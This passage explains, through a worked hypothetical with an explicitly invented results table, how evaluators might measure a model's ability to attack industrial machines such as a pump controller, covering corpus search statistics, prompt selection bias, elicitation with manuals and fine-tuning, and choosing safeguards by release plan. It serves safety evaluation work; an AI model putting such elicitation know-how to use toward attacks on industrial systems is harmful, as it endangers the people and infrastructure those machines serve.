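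The evaluators build 40 tasks in a sealed simulation, each with a result that a program can check. They use 20 for development and keep the other 20 for the final test. They also test an older model that they believe contains little information about these machines. Before they start, they decide which scores would require which safeguards.

The evaluators begin with the training data, including the reinforcement learning tasks. A classifier searches a corpus of 2 billion documents and flags 40,000. The evaluators read 200 of these and find 120 relevant, which suggests that about 24,000 of the flagged documents are relevant. The search shows that the model had material to learn from, and it may turn up languages and types of machine that the evaluators had not planned to test. It can't show that the model learned anything from this material.

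The search also cannot show that the corpus contains few other relevant documents. Suppose the evaluators read 3,000 documents that the classifier did not flag and find nothing relevant. They can then be 95% confident that at most about 0.1% of unflagged documents are relevant, but in a corpus of this size that could still be 2 million documents. To lower that limit to 24,000, they would have to read about 250,000 unflagged documents and still find nothing relevant. Finding relevant documents is therefore much more informative than finding none.

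Next, the evaluators write ten prompts, some imitating the exercises and manuals the search found. They should not simply choose the most common format. In PaLM's corpus, the most common format for the four high-resource languages labeled translations with the language's name in English, but this format scored lowest of the four when PaLM translated into those languages without examples.

The evaluators compare the prompts on the development tasks and use only the best one in the final test. Reporting that prompt's development score would overstate the model's ability, because a prompt can score best partly by chance. If the model had a 20% chance of solving any given task with each of ten prompts, and the results were independent, it would solve an average of four of the 20 development tasks per prompt, but about seven with the prompt that happened to score best.

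They then add a reference manual and several solved exercises to the prompt. Finally, they fine-tune both models on a few thousand other solved exercises. The table gives invented results for the 20 final tasks.

| | New model | Older model |
|---|---|---|
| One plain prompt | 0 | 0 |
| Best of ten prompts | 3 | 0 |
| Manual and solved exercises added | 7 | 1 |
| After fine-tuning | 12 | 3 |

The zero in the first row is only weak evidence that the model lacks the ability, because a model that solved 14% of such tasks would still fail all 20 about one time in 20. The three tasks solved in the second row show that the new model has some of the ability, since a better-worded request contains almost no information about how to attack a pump controller. The model may be able to solve more than three.

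The score in the third row may have improved because the exercises showed the model what a good answer looks like, or because the manual supplied facts that it lacked. The evaluators can test which explanation is right by substituting a manual and exercises of the same length and layout on an unrelated subject. If the score falls back to three, the content made the difference. The score of seven matters for safety either way, because an attacker can also get a manual.

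Fine-tuning is the hardest step to interpret. The new model gained five tasks and the older one gained two. The new model may already have had knowledge that the training brought out, or it may simply learn faster. Training both models on 100, 1,000 and 10,000 exercises would help distinguish these explanations, since a large jump after only 100 would be hard to explain as new learning. If neither model had improved, the evaluators could conclude only that this amount of training was not enough.

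The score that should be used to choose safeguards depends on how the company plans to release the model. If it publishes the weights, anyone can fine-tune the model, so the relevant score is at least 12. If it offers the model only through its own website and prevents theft of the weights, 7 is a better estimate of what users could achieve, unless they find a better prompt.

The company could test that last possibility by having a second team try to beat the first team's score, as METR also suggests. If the model solves 11 tasks with the second team's new prompts and no fine-tuning, the first team's score of seven was a serious underestimate, and the company should also doubt the first team's low scores for other abilities.
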